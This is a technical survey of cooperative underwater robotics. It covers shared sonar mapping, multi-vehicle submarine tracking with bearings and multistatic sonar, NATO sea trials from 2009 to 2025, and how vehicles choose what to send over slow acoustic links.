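Compression more than halved the traffic. McConnell and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, though the error rose by 37% at one site and 23% at the other. Nobody had measured the vehicles' true positions, so the experimenters compared each vehicle's estimate of its teammates with the teammates' own maps, which had been lined up by hand. The error figures therefore measure agreement between vehicles rather than accuracy.

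The traffic figures cover only the contents of the messages, and the three-vehicle team still needed about 12 times the planning rate. McConnell and colleagues compare the team's traffic with a modem that reaches 5,400 bits a second over long range, and it fits within that rate. A marina also has many similar pilings, so descriptors of different places often look alike. Every false match leads a vehicle to send a point cloud that the receiver then discards.

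DRACo-SLAM2 groups the points into objects and describes each one by the centre, length and breadth of a rectangle around it. Two vehicles compare the sizes of their objects and the distances between them. This roughly aligns the two maps, so the software no longer has to search every possible shift and rotation. Huang and colleagues claim a tenfold gain in computing speed. They report 1.55 s per step against 10.1 s for the older version, which is closer to sevenfold, although the new version tested over four times as many matches in that time. However, the object map is ten times the size of the old descriptor and vehicles share it at every step, so the older version may well be the better choice on a slow link.

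### Landmarks, and a map held at the surface

Paull and colleagues designed their method for much slower links. Two simulated vehicles follow tracks at right angles to each other to survey the seabed for mines, and onboard software picks out mine-like objects. Each packet contains the vehicle's displacement since its last confirmed contact, the positions of the objects it has found since then, and the uncertainty of each.

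The difficult part of sharing a map is sending its uncertainties. All the objects that a vehicle reports share the error in its own position, and a complete description of those shared errors grows with the square of the number of objects. Paull and colleagues replace it with a separate uncertainty for each object, made large enough that the simplified version never understates the uncertainty in the full one. The packet then grows only in proportion to the number of objects. Vehicles don't forward what they received from others, which prevents double counting and keeps packet size independent of team size. Packets still grow during a long gap in communication if the vehicle keeps finding objects.

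With one packet sent every 10 s and half of all packets lost, the simulated team's position uncertainty stayed bounded and close to what it would have been with unlimited communication. Without communication, it kept growing. The team used about 150 bits a second, an eighth of what the three-vehicle DRACo-SLAM team used. But its vehicles started from GPS positions, so they already shared a coordinate system and could largely tell from position when they had seen the same object. DRACo-SLAM does not assume a shared coordinate system at the start, which is partly why it has to send more.

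*Above and Below* computes the joint map in one place, so the vehicles don't have to reach agreement among themselves. A surface craft scans piers, seawalls and bridge supports with a laser while two underwater vehicles scan the same structures with sonar. The underwater vehicles send up their compressed echoes, which the surface craft matches with its laser scans to correct the paths of all three vehicles. The bulky laser data never has to travel through the water. Traffic averaged 0.95 to 3.4 kilobits a second, depending on the site.

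The full version reduced the average position error for both vehicles at all three test sites, compared with each vehicle mapping alone. The smallest reduction was half a metre, from 5.9 m to 5.4 m, and the largest was over 5 m, from 8.9 m to 3.7 m. However, the design assumes that the vehicles stay in contact with the surface craft throughout the mission. A vehicle that loses contact must rely on its own dead reckoning.

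### How one false match bends the map

Suppose vehicle B starts a 400 m line with a correct match to vehicle A's map. At the far end it mistakes one piling for its neighbour, 15 m further east. By then its dead reckoning has a standard deviation of 8 m, while each match has a stated accuracy of half a metre. The software therefore gives the matches more weight and stretches B's estimated path to fit them. The end of the line moves almost 15 m and the middle about 7.5 m, and every object that B mapped along the way moves with them. The screening test from the previous section wouldn't catch the mistake, because 15 m is less than two standard deviations. Afterwards, B's stated uncertainty at the end of the line is about half a metre.

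In the *Above and Below* trials, one vehicle's average error at the bridge site was 15.2 m without the consistency test and 2.8 m with it. When the software matched runs of only three sonar views, 7 of 12 vehicle results failed outright, but none failed with runs of 30 or more. The consistency test sometimes discards correct matches, however, and at the harbour site it raised one vehicle's error from 4.3 m to 5.4 m.

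False matches can also agree with each other. Huang and colleagues show three neighbouring sonar views that all align wrongly in nearly the same way, so a test for agreement would tend to accept them. They therefore check matches with one teammate against matches with another. On simulated data, this cut the error in one vehicle's picture of the team from 2.4 m to 1.2 m. But it made almost no difference when the software recomputed the whole team's paths together, and it presumably offers little to a team of two.

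### Two vehicles with different maps

In DRACo-SLAM, each vehicle computes its own map from its own data and the messages it has received. If one vehicle finds a match, corrects its past positions and broadcasts the correction, a vehicle that misses the message keeps the old positions. The second vehicle's map is still consistent with all the data it has, and the system has no step in which two vehicles compare their finished maps, so neither would detect the discrepancy.

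In the last row of the results table, where vehicles stopped re-sending corrected positions, the average error was two to four times that of the otherwise identical version, and the average heading error reached 18–20°. This is an extreme case because every correction was missing. Losing a single correction would usually do less harm, but some loss is close to certain on an acoustic link. Even without loss, small differences arise because vehicles don't re-send changes below a set threshold.

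### Almost everything so far is replay

In the published tests, none of these underwater systems has shared a map over a live acoustic link. DRACo-SLAM and its successor passed messages between programs on one computer, which doesn't reproduce the delays and lost messages that occur at sea. Paull and colleagues simulated the vehicles, the seabed and the modem. No vehicle dived for the recordings in *Above and Below*. A boat collected the underwater data with a sonar on a pole, so the recordings have accurate GPS positions to compare against. Trials with real acoustic communication are still listed as future work.

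Much earlier, Walter and Leonard had underwater teams in mind in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperative SLAM*, but they tested three robots on land. Durrant and colleagues' fleet uses live acoustic links to share positions, not maps. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) used real acoustic data from vehicle teams in *Decentralized Gaussian Process Classification and an Application in Subsea Robotics*, but their map shows where messages get through.

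Field conditions could easily change the results. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) describes land robots with links measured in megabytes, and even there the mapping software eventually needed to send more data than the links could carry. Some of the candidate matches were also false.

### Three mines, three reports, and the wrong map

Suppose two vehicles search a channel that contains three objects on an east–west line at 200 m, 400 m and 415 m from the launch point. Vehicle A's position estimate is 8 m too far east and vehicle B's is 9 m too far west. Each vehicle misses one object. The team treats any two reports within 10 m of each other as the same object.

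| Real object | A reports | B reports | Summary sent to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 208 m | 191 m | Two objects, at 207 m and 192 m |
| 400 m | 408 m | missed | One object at 407 m, seen by both vehicles |
| 415 m | missed | 406 m | (merged with the object above) |

The second error partly causes the first. The team treats the merged reports at 408 m and 406 m as a match and moves each map by 1 m to fit. It then assumes the maps are aligned, although they are still 15 m apart. Before the match, the software could have attributed the gap between 208 m and 191 m to navigation error, but now it treats the gap as real and counts one object as two.

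The supervisor sees three objects, which happens to be the right number, but the entry at 407 m combines two objects. That entry looks the most reliable because both vehicles reported it, and the summary contains no sign of the error.

Eškinja, Nađ and Đapić explain in *Multiple Autonomous Systems in Underwater Mine Countermeasures Mission* that a vehicle has to find a suspected mine again and verify it before anyone neutralises it. That would catch some of the mistakes. A vehicle sent to 407 m might see objects on both sides, but if it stops at the first, the other stays in the channel after the supervisor has crossed off the contact. Visits to 207 m and 192 m would lead to the same object. If that object is destroyed on the first visit, the vehicle making the second will find nothing, and the supervisor can't tell whether the contact was false or the vehicle missed a mine.

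A larger merging distance wouldn't solve this. At 20 m the team would correctly combine the two reports of the first object, but it would still wrongly merge the other two. Sending all four original reports, each labelled with the vehicle that made it, would help more. This adds one 12-byte report, which takes about a second to send at 100 bits a second. The supervisor could then see that A's reported position is 17 m east of B's for one pair and only 2 m east for the other. The pairs can't both be single objects unless one vehicle's error changed sharply in between, which would be a good reason to search around 400 m again before declaring the channel clear.

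## How do several vehicles track a submarine together?

Unlike a mine, a submarine keeps moving while a team works out where it is, and it usually moves faster than the vehicles looking for it. Ten vehicles might need 40 s for one round of messages. In that time, a submarine at 10 knots covers about 200 m, while a vehicle at 1.2 m/s covers about 50 m. The vehicles can't keep up, so the team depends on having members in different places.

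Tracking starts with contacts, which are single sonar detections that may or may not come from a real target. Software links contacts that could have come from the same object into a track, an estimate of that object's position and motion over time.

### Listening and pinging

Passive sonar picks up a target's noise without revealing the listener, but modern submarines are very quiet, and navies now often look for them in coastal waters full of noise from ships and animals. In *Adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles for littoral surveillance*, Kemna, Hamilton and colleagues (2011) attribute the growing interest in active sonar to these difficulties. In active sonar, a source sends out a ping and a receiver picks up the echo. This works on a silent target, but the seabed and the surface also return echoes, which cause false contacts. The ping also reveals the source, but in multistatic sonar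 the receivers can stay quiet.

A receiver that knows when and where the ping started can locate a target from one echo. Suppose the source is 2,000 m south of a vehicle, and an echo arrives from due east 4 s after the ping. At 1,500 m/s, the sound has travelled 6,000 m from the source to the target and then to the vehicle. Only one point due east fits, 2,667 m from the vehicle and 3,333 m from the source. The method fails if the target is almost directly between the source and the receiver, because the echo then arrives together with the much louder ping.

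A passive vehicle listens for a target's noise and measures the direction it comes from, called its bearing. It sends no ping, so it can't time an echo to find the distance, and the target could be anywhere along the bearing line. Loudness doesn't reveal the distance either, because a faint sound might come from a quiet submarine nearby or a loud ship far away. One vehicle can sometimes estimate the distance by changing course and watching how the bearing shifts, but this takes time, and the target may turn in the meantime. Two vehicles in different places can get a position straight away from the point where their bearings cross.

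### Left or right?

Many of these vehicles tow a line array, a row of underwater microphones on a cable. Software calculates a sound's bearing from the small differences in when it reaches each microphone. But a sound 40° to the left of the cable produces the same differences as one 40° to the right, so each real contact also appears as a mirror image on the other side.

The vehicle can distinguish the real target from its mirror image by turning. If it turns by 30°, the real target's bearing stays the same, while the mirror image's bearing shifts by 60°. For a target 1,500 m away, this moves the false position by 1,500 m. A submarine can't travel that far between two pings, so the track on the mirror image should break.

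The array's heading also affects accuracy. The array measures bearings best at broadside, at right angles to the cable, and worst at endfire, directly ahead or behind, so a vehicle heading straight for a target gets its least accurate bearings. Kemna and colleagues set the bearing uncertainty at endfire to 18.2°, which corresponds to nearly 500 m at a distance of 1,500 m.

### Two crossing bearings

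Suppose vehicle A is 2,828 m due west of vehicle B. A hears a target to the north-east and B hears it to the north-west, so the two bearing lines cross 2,000 m from each vehicle. If each bearing has a standard deviation of 2°, the sideways error at that distance is 2,000 × tan 2°, or about 70 m. Because the lines cross at right angles, each bearing limits the error along the other line, and the estimated position has a standard deviation of about 70 m in both directions.

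Now move the vehicles closer together but keep each of them 2,000 m from the target. If s is the sideways error of each bearing and γ is the angle at which the bearings cross, the errors along the two axes are

s / √(1 + cos γ) and s / √(1 − cos γ).

The larger error points roughly towards the vehicles.

| Crossing angle | Distance between vehicles | Smaller error | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
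| 90° | 2,828 m | 70 m | 70 m |
| 45° | 1,531 m | 53 m | 129 m |
| 20° | 695 m | 50 m | 284 m |
| 10° | 349 m | 50 m | 566 m |

Vehicles that stay close together can exchange messages more reliably, but they are poorly positioned to judge the submarine's distance. Better sensors only partly compensate. When the bearings cross at 10°, halving the bearing error still leaves an error of 283 m, four times that of the original sensors when the bearings cross at 90°.

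The mirror images also depend on the geometry. If both vehicles are heading east, along the line that joins them, A's false bearing points south-east and B's points south-west. These bearings also cross, 2,000 m away on the wrong side, and a single pair of measurements cannot show which crossing is real. If both are heading north, the false bearings point away from each other and never meet.

The calculation also assumes known vehicle positions and simultaneous bearings. If A's bearing is 40 s old, a 10-knot target has moved 200 m since then, nearly three times the error in the best case above. Tracking software can update the old bearing using the target's estimated speed, but this stops working if the target turns.

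### From contacts to tracks

Most contacts are false, so tracking software usually confirms a track only after repeated contacts. It predicts where each possible target should be at the next ping and looks for a contact within a limited area around that point. It might, for example, require four contacts in four attempts.

Gerad, Coraluppi and colleagues tested this in *Benchmark Analysis of NURC Multistatic Tracking Capability* (2006), using a simulated three-hour run with one target, two sources and two receivers. The four source–receiver pairs produced 40 contacts a minute, or 7,200 in all. They tracked the target with each pair alone and then with all four together. The table shows some of their results.

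| Contacts used | Rule for a new track | Share of time on target | False tracks per hour | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1, receiver 1 | 5 of 5 | 39% | 0.3 | 153 m |
| Source 1, receiver 2 | 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.0 | 743 m |
| Source 3, receiver 2 | 4 of 4 | 67% | 2.0 | 1,162 m |
| All four pairs | 4 of 4 | 74% | 8.3 | 356 m |
| All four pairs | 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.3 | 447 m |
| All four pairs | 6 of 6 | 58% | 0 | 439 m |

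Averaged over all the rules tested, the error was 544 m with four pairs and between 752 m and 1,208 m with one, but the advantage was not uniform. One pair working alone was accurate to 153 m during the 39% of the run in which it tracked the target, and another tracked the target for as long as all four pairs did under the same rule. Two of the single pairs had a larger average error than the raw contacts, whose error was 915 m, so a tracker with too little data can make the position estimate worse.

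### Contacts, tracks or probabilities?

The simulation put every contact into one tracker without accounting for the communication this would require. An underwater team has to decide how much processing to do before it transmits. A vehicle can send all its contacts for another computer to track, run its own tracker and send only the resulting tracks, or send a map of how likely the target is to be in each part of the area.

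For example, a vehicle might send 8 bytes for each contact (its bearing, range, strength and time) and another 8 for its own position and clock. A track would take 32 bytes to hold two numbers for position, two for velocity, ten for their covariance, a label and a time. A probability map of a 10 km square, divided into 100 m cells at one byte each, would take 10,000 bytes.

| What the vehicle sends | Bytes | Time at 100 bits/s |
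|---|---|---|
| One track | 32 | 2.6 s |
| 10 contacts from one ping | 88 | 7 s |
| 200 contacts from one ping | 1,608 | 2.1 minutes |
| Probability map | 10,000 | 13 minutes |

Tracks require the least data to send, but a weak target may give each vehicle too few contacts to start a track. Three vehicles with two contacts each might have enough evidence between them, but they can't combine it if they send only confirmed tracks.

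Gerad and colleagues compared the two approaches using models, simulated contacts and data from a sea trial with the Netherlands. They conclude that central and distributed tracking have "complementary strengths":

- When all the sensors detect the target regularly and false contacts are rare, a central tracker that receives every contact does marginally better.
- When the target fades in and out and few sensors detect it at any one time, it is better for each sensor to run its own tracker and for the team to combine the tracks.
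- When there are many false contacts, the central tracker does better.

The persistence rule is one likely reason for the second result, which may seem odd because the central tracker has all the same data. If only one sensor in four can detect the target, the central tracker finds a contact in about one attempt out of four and never gets five in a row, but the tracker on that one sensor can.

The third result depends on how often new data arrive. Suppose the target's speed is uncertain by 2 m/s. After 60 s without data, the software has to search a further 120 m in every direction. After 30 s it has to search only a further 60 m, which is a quarter of the area and contains about a quarter as many false contacts. In one run of the sea trial, with around 200 contacts per ping for each source–receiver pair, the single-pair trackers couldn't hold the target, so combining their tracks would have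 failed too. The central tracker did follow the target.

That trial used two ships that exchanged contacts by radio. Over an acoustic link, 200 contacts from one vehicle's single ping would take more than two minutes to send. An underwater team therefore doesn't have time to send every contact in the conditions where a central tracker helps most. Sending only the strongest contacts would save time but discard the faint ones, which are likely to include a quiet submarine.

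A lost contact is gone unless the vehicle repeats it, whereas the next track report largely replaces a lost one. Contacts are safer to combine, because a receiver can recognise a copy by its time and sender, while tracks passed back and forth between vehicles again risk double counting. A central tracker is also a single point of failure. If it drops out, the contacts sent to it are lost.

A probability map takes a lot of data to send, but unlike a single track, it can show that the target may be in either of two separate places, as when a vehicle hasn't yet resolved the left–right ambiguity. Two tracks, each with a probability, could show the same thing in about 70 bytes, so the full map is probably more useful inside a vehicle's computer than on the link. *Cognitive multistatic AUV networks* (Braca, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2014) uses complete probability distributions this way, to plan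 each vehicle's path according to the information the network still lacks.

### A consensus tracker from 2025

If every vehicle runs its own tracker, the team needs a rule for combining the results. *Consensus Tracking of an Underwater Vehicle Using Weighted Harmonic Mean Density* (Dubey and Bhaumik, 2025) proposes one and tests it in simulation. The simulation has 100 floating listening buoys scattered over a 10 km square, which is divided into four regions with a tracker in each. Every tracker takes bearings from two buoys in its region, estimates the target's position and velocity, and sends this estimate with its covariance to the other three.

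Each estimate is a probability distribution p(x), which gives the probability of the target being at x. The combined distribution is their weighted harmonic mean:

p(x) ∝ 1 / (ω₁/p₁(x) + ω₂/p₂(x) + … + ω_N/p_N(x))

The weights ω add up to one. If any tracker with a significant weight gives a position a very low probability, its term becomes very large and the combined probability falls close to zero. A position therefore scores well only if all the trackers give it a reasonable probability. A single wrong and overconfident tracker could nearly rule out the submarine's true position.

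If two trackers agree on the position, with standard deviations of 10 m and 30 m, Dubey and Bhaumik's approximation with equal weights gives a combined standard deviation of 10.5 m. A filter that assumed the estimates were independent would give 9.5 m. If both standard deviations are 10 m, the approximation gives exactly 10 m, as covariance intersection would.

A computer chooses the weights so that the combined distribution is, as nearly as possible, equally different from each of the originals. This gave the most weight to trackers close to the target. The simulated target moved at 10 knots for 36 minutes, and each bearing had an error of 2°. The four trackers had average position errors of 40 to 68 m individually and 22 m combined on a straight course, and 40 to 76 m individually and 23 m combined on a curved course. Individual trackers lost the target by more than 1 km in up to 2.3% of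 runs, but the combined estimate never did.

The harmonic mean was hardly more accurate than a weighted geometric mean, the older alternative, but it is easier to compute. The test conditions favored both methods, because there was only one target, the buoys didn't drift, and each tracker received every other tracker's estimate.

Each estimate is small enough for an acoustic link, at 32 bytes by the calculation above. But trackers in the middle of their regions are up to 7 km apart, so the sound takes almost 5 s to arrive. Four time slots of 7.3 s make a round of 29 s, about twice the 15 s interval in the simulation. If some messages failed, the trackers would also combine different sets of estimates and no longer reach the same answer.

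### NATO's trials with a single vehicle, 2009–2013

Much of the published work at sea comes from NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, formerly the NATO Undersea Research Centre. Its early trials tested whether one vehicle could do the sonar processing normally done on a ship.

During the GLINT09 trial in summer 2009, a vehicle with a towed array processed sonar data on board and formed tracks from it. Hughes, Hamilton and Kemna (2010) report in *Antisubmarine warfare applications for autonomous underwater vehicles* that the vehicle detected an active sound source and manoeuvred in response. Kemna and colleagues believe this was the first time a vehicle at sea had processed active sonar on board for anti-submarine work. The steering rule was simple, and the result shows that the system worked but not how well it could follow a submarine.

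GLINT10, a year later, produced more detailed results. A source on the seabed off Elba sent out a one-second ping every 12 s. The target was an echo repeater, a device that records each ping and plays it back louder, which the experimenters hung 50 m below a ship. In three runs with the ship stationary, the vehicle did the following without human help:

1. It travelled along a rectangular track, turned the array's signals into contacts and passed them to the tracker.
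2. After 15 updates, or about three minutes, it turned by 30° to break any tracks on mirror images.
3. After another 15 updates, it scored every remaining track by the strength of its echoes and by how long it had lasted, and chose the highest.
4. For half an hour, it predicted the error in the target's position at the next ping for every possible heading, in steps of half a degree. Software combined this preference with limits on speed, depth and sharp turns, and did so about four times a second.

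The rule favours headings that keep the target at broadside. In the third run, the vehicle accordingly circled the ship.

| Run | Separate tracks formed | Tracks the vehicle followed | Updates on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 7 | 144 of 149 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 133 of 149 |
| 3 | 36 | 1 | 149 of 149 |

These are good results, though "on target" meant mostly within 500 m of it, and the vehicle started the third run only about 1,500 m away. In the first of the two weaker runs, a configuration error cut off the data on the array's heading. In the second, the artificial echo was so loud that it distorted the software's estimate of the background noise. The experimenters turned the echo down before the third run.

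Each run had one target but produced at least 36 tracks, so the result depended heavily on choosing the right track. Choosing the strongest, longest-lasting track makes sense when the experimenters control the strength of the target's echo. It would be much less reliable with a quiet submarine near a wreck that returns a strong echo on every ping.

On the research ship *Alliance*, the crew saw the vehicle's tracks and its position, both sent by sound. The screen showed two different paths for the vehicle, one from each of its modems, because the reports arrived with different delays. At one point the vehicle was further south than either path showed. An operator could send a message to change what the vehicle was doing, but would have been relying on these delayed reports.

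GLINT10's steering rule planned only one ping ahead. At COLLAB13 in 2013, CMRE tested a version that planned over several steps, again using a single vehicle with a towed array as the receiver. Ferri, Munafo and colleagues (2014), in *Results from COLLAB13 sea trial on tracking underwater targets with AUVs*, describe how it compared sequences of headings and chose the one with the smallest expected error in the target's position. Planning further ahead lets the vehicle accept a poor view now to get a better one later. But three possible headings at each of ten steps already give 59,049 sequences, so the engineers had to simplify the search to fit the vehicle's computer. They report that it worked better than following a fixed route. For a team, this means a supervisor can approve an aim, such as reducing the error, without knowing which route a vehicle will take.

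### Several listeners, 2022–2025

CMRE later took its vehicles to the 2017 Dynamic Mongoose exercise, where Tesei and colleagues tested the navigation described earlier. By 2022 it had a passive tracking network of two seabed sensors and two vehicles towing arrays. It used this network off Portugal that September in two consecutive exercises, REPMUS 22 and Dynamic Messenger 2022.

All four listeners measured bearings only. In *Passive Multi-Sensor Fusion for Tracking Underwater Targets*, Soldi, Ferri and colleagues (2024) used a filter to combine these bearings. The filter keeps several competing explanations of the data, such as that all the bearings come from one target, that there are two targets, or that one of the bearings is false. Later measurements make some explanations more likely and rule out others. Soldi and colleagues conclude that this method allows near-real-time monitoring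 of large areas. Their summary of the trial doesn't give a position error, so the results are hard to compare with the simulations above.

At Dynamic Messenger the centre also used an occupancy grid, which divides the sea into cells and stores the probability that each one contains a target. If a cell starts at 1% and a sensor reports a detection that is eight times as likely with a target there as without one, the probability rises to about 7.5%. A similar report from an independent second sensor raises it to 39%. The grid can combine reports from very different sensors, because each report only has to include how much it changes the odds of a target in each cell.

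*Alliance* towed a sound source and served as the network's control station. LePage (2023) reports in *Dynamic Messenger 2022* that the vehicles carried out cooperative missions and that the network exchanged messages with the exercise's operations centre ashore, where people received a fused picture and could send back new high-level tasks. In a survey task, the network followed a target of opportunity, one that nobody had arranged for the test. LePage calls the localisation and tracking "good" but gives no error figures. He also says that tracking good enough to support an engagement still needs to be developed, which suggests that the 2022 tracks fell short of that standard.

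In October 2023 CMRE tested a larger passive network north of Elba, in a trial called MED-ASWAN23. CMRE's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes how vehicles and fixed sensors sent contacts to each other by sound in real time and combined them into tracks. This is fairly direct evidence that sending contacts can work over a live acoustic link, though CMRE doesn't say how many contacts each message contained or how many messages were lost.

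The engineers also changed how the vehicles choose their next action. Older vehicles used a finite-state machine, a fixed list of modes with rules for switching between them, such as the search, turn and follow modes of GLINT10. The new software used behaviour trees, which arrange small actions in branches and try alternatives if one fails. CMRE says this improved the network's overall performance, but doesn't separate the effect of the new software from that of the extra sensors.

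The COLD25 trial in 2025 had the most realistic target, a real submarine provided by the Italian Navy rather than an echo repeater. CMRE's *Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2026) shows an underwater vehicle and a glider in use at the trial, and quotes the commander of Italy's submarine forces on the value of testing in an "operationally relevant environment". But COLD25 also has the least public evidence of the trials. CMRE doesn't say how many vehicles took part, what they decided for themselves, what their operators saw, or whether the vehicles tracked the submarine.

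### Eleven gliders and a cooperating target

A team of eleven gliders (five Slocums and six SeaExplorers) took part in the REPMUS exercise in Portugal in September 2025. Each carried a passive sensor that could measure the direction of a sound. According to JASCO's *Underwater glider swarm demonstrates persistent maritime surveillance and ASW barrier operations*, they detected and located a Gavia underwater vehicle in near real time. The company's heat map from 11 September shows the gliders' positions and the target's estimated location.

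This account comes from JASCO, which took part in the experiment. Teledyne, another participant, makes both the Slocum gliders and the Gavia that served as the target. The result may still be right, but the account does not give the position error, false-alarm rate or detection range. JASCO claims better bearing accuracy and shorter delays but does not say compared with what.

The account also doesn't explain how the gliders worked together. A computer ashore could combine bearings from all eleven without the gliders exchanging any messages with each other. That would be useful for watching a strait, and would avoid many of the problems of getting the gliders to agree. But it would provide little evidence of whether they could coordinate if they lost contact with the shore.

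### A track is not an identification

A good track shows where something is and how it moves. Deciding whether it is a submarine is a separate step, usually called classification, and deciding whether the submarine is hostile is another. Gerad and colleagues suggest some simple tests for classification: software can remove stationary tracks, which probably come from wrecks or rocks, and tracks that are too fast for a submarine or change speed and heading too erratically. These tests can't distinguish a submarine sitting still on the seabed from a wreck, or a friendly submarine from a hostile one that moves the same way.

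The trials described here mostly tested detection, localisation and tracking. GLINT10 had no target classification, and its vehicles followed the track with the highest score. The published accounts of the later trials do not report how often a vehicle correctly told a submarine from something else, and none describes a test of whether a vehicle could identify a hostile submarine. CMRE lists classification among the aims of its current programme.

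Most trials include a target whose position the experimenters know, but a team guarding a strait might wait for months with no submarine present. At the four-pair simulation's rate of 1.3 false tracks an hour, the team would produce more than 900 in a month. The strictest setting produced none in three hours, but that test is too short to rule out a rate of even one an hour. A person or additional software would have to dismiss nearly all the tracks without dismissing the real one, often using only a 32-byte summary.

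## How does a vehicle decide what to transmit, and when?

A vehicle in the middle of a search always has more to report than it can send, so each turn to transmit is a choice. Sending a message makes sense if

p × V > channel cost + energy cost + exposure cost

where p is the probability that the receiver decodes the message and V is the improvement it would bring to the team's result. The channel cost is what teammates could have done with the same seconds of airtime, and the exposure cost is the harm to expect from an adversary hearing the transmission.

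### Value, age and surprise

V is the value of information. If U is a score for the team's result, then

V = E[U with the message] − E[U without it]

where E means the expected value, given that the receiver does whatever looks best with the information it has. A message that wouldn't change what anyone does has no value, however accurate it is. V is hard to calculate at sea because the sender has to guess what the receiver already knows and how it would react, so engineers often use something simpler.

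The age of information is the time since the newest report that got through was made:

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is that report's timestamp. For a vehicle that reports every T seconds, with a delay of d and independent losses, the average age is d + T(1/p − ½). With a turn every 40 s, that gives 60 s plus the delay if half the reports arrive. Keeping the age low is easy to program, but it treats a vehicle on a long straight line the same as one that has just turned.

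Event-triggered transmission deals with that by sending only surprises. The vehicle transmits when

|x − x̂| > δ

where x is what it measures, x̂ is what the receiver would predict, and δ is a threshold. Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili (2019), in *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles*, tried this with one vehicle at three sites in New Jersey. Its motion sensors produced 56 bytes a second, more than four times the planning rate of 100 bits a second. While the measurements matched the prediction, the vehicle sent only check-point packets to stay in step with the control centre. A surprise triggered a 32-byte priority packet. If the event was urgent, the vehicle could leave its planned path immediately and let the operator decide afterwards whether it should return.

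The weakness is that silence can mean either that the vehicle has nothing to report or that its message was lost. In the algorithm that Rahmati and colleagues published, the vehicle sends the priority packet once, then follows its own path until a command arrives. If the packet is lost, the operator still has the old plan, and the only hint of a change is that the check-points have stopped. The rule also misses any error that both ends share. If a vehicle has drifted without detecting it, its estimated position still matches the prediction, so it sends nothing.

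### One slot, three messages

At the GLINT10 trial, a vehicle's status report was 27 bytes long and a contact report was 29 (Schneider, 2013, *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*). A 30-byte slot can hold only one of them. If the vehicle also detects a small leak, it has a third report of similar length to send.

These values are invented, but a vehicle would need to do this kind of arithmetic. Its last report got through 160 s ago, so at 1.5 m/s its teammates' record of its position may be 240 m out. The contact has a 50% chance of being real, and if it is, it would cut the error in the submarine's estimated position by 180 m. Telling the supervisor about the leak now would reduce the chance of losing the $300,000 vehicle from 20% to 5%.

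| Message | Error in submarine's position removed | Error in vehicle's position removed | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | 30 m | 240 m | $9,000 |
| New contact | 90 m | 0 | $0 |
| Fault report | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |

If only the submarine matters, the vehicle should send the contact. If the aim is to prevent collisions between vehicles, the position report is best, and if it is to recover the vehicle, the fault report is. If both the submarine and the vehicle matter, the choice depends on how many dollars a metre is worth. The fault report is better below $500 a metre, and the contact is better above that. Someone has to choose this value before launch, and may well do so unknowingly when setting priorities in a configuration file.

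All three messages fill the slot, so they cost the same to send, and that cost matters only in deciding whether to transmit at all. Suppose transmitting carries a 1% chance of losing the vehicle, for an expected loss of $3,000. At $100 a metre, the contact is worth $9,000 if it arrives, but only $1,350 if it has a 15% chance of arriving, so the vehicle should stay silent or wait until it reaches a better position. The fault report is worth $6,750 at the same odds, so it should still be sent.

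Smaller messages would make the choice easier. At the sizes used earlier for tracking, a bare contact takes 8 bytes and the vehicle's position and clock take another 8, which leaves 14 bytes for the fault.

### Packing and queueing

The Dynamic Compact Control Language (DCCL), which Schneider developed at MIT, makes messages small by using what engineers already know about the data. The designer of a message states the range and precision of each number, and the software gives it

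⌈log₂((max − min) × 10^precision + 1)⌉ bits

where the brackets mean rounding up. Salinity between 25 and 40, to two decimal places, has 1,501 possible values and fits in 11 bits, where an ordinary computer number takes 32 or more. Schneider and Schmidt, in *Goby-Acomms version 2*, pack ten samples of depth, temperature and salinity into 35 bytes, compared with 81 in Google's general-purpose Protocol Buffers format.

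The drawback of this saving is that an optional field arrives blank if a reading falls outside the range the designer expected. A failing sensor or a vehicle far below its planned depth can easily produce such readings, so the ranges for safety data should be wide.

Positions compress even better, because the sender and receiver can both predict them. The sender transmits only the difference between the prediction and its estimated position, using the shortest codes for the most likely differences. On data from GLINT10, Schneider reduced a three-dimensional position from 96 bits to about 13.5. In a 2012 field trial, sending positions at five-second intervals used 12.6% of the available throughput. But each difference builds on the last, so the vehicle has to resend any that get lost. When the supervisor needs only the latest position, Schneider calculates that this method uses less data than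 sending complete positions until losses reach a threshold of 65% or higher, depending on packet size. At the 85% loss measured at 1,030 m off La Spezia, complete positions might be the better choice.

Goby, the communications software that DCCL was originally part of, decides which message goes next. Its queue was a response to a failure at the GLINT08 trial in 2008. The team's vehicle produced status, contact and track reports, and the simple queue used at the time always sent the most important type first. Once the vehicle detected a target, contact and track reports filled the whole channel, so the crew knew where the targets were but stopped receiving the status reports that gave their own vehicle's position.

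In Goby, priority grows while a type of message waits:

P(t) = V_base × (t − t_last) / ttl

V_base is the importance of that type, t_last is when the vehicle last sent one, and ttl ("time to live") is how long a message stays in the queue before the software deletes it. The GLINT10 settings included:

| Message | Bytes | V_base | ttl | Priority gained per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track report | 29 | 4 | 300 s | 0.80 |
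| Status report | 27 | 1.5 | 300 s | 0.30 |
| Contact report | 29 | 2 | 600 s | 0.20 |
| Water measurements | 256 | 1 | 1,800 s | 0.03 |
| Past positions | 29 | 0.4 | 1,800 s | 0.01 |

Status reports have a lower base value than contacts but gain priority faster. If the vehicle always has tracks, contacts and status reports waiting, it sends a status report in about one slot in four or five.

Unimportant messages can wait a long time. In one of Schneider's examples, the gaps between turns lengthen from 50 s to 200 s, and a low-value sensor report is not sent at all in nearly 16 minutes. By the formula, it would first be sent after 22.5 minutes. In his simulations, this queue scored higher than two simpler queues when the vehicle nearly always had messages waiting and the receiver's need for message types it hadn't heard lately grew quickly. When that need grew slowly, a plain fixed-priority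 queue did better.

The software can put two 16-byte messages into one 32-byte packet, but it doesn't split a long message across several, since losing one piece could make the rest useless. GobySoft's *DCCL* is now a separate project for very slow links of any kind, including satellite.

### Moving in order to be heard

A vehicle can also change p by moving somewhere with better reception. According to *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (2022), planners for underwater robots often assign a value to communicating at each moment and search for opportunities to communicate along the route.

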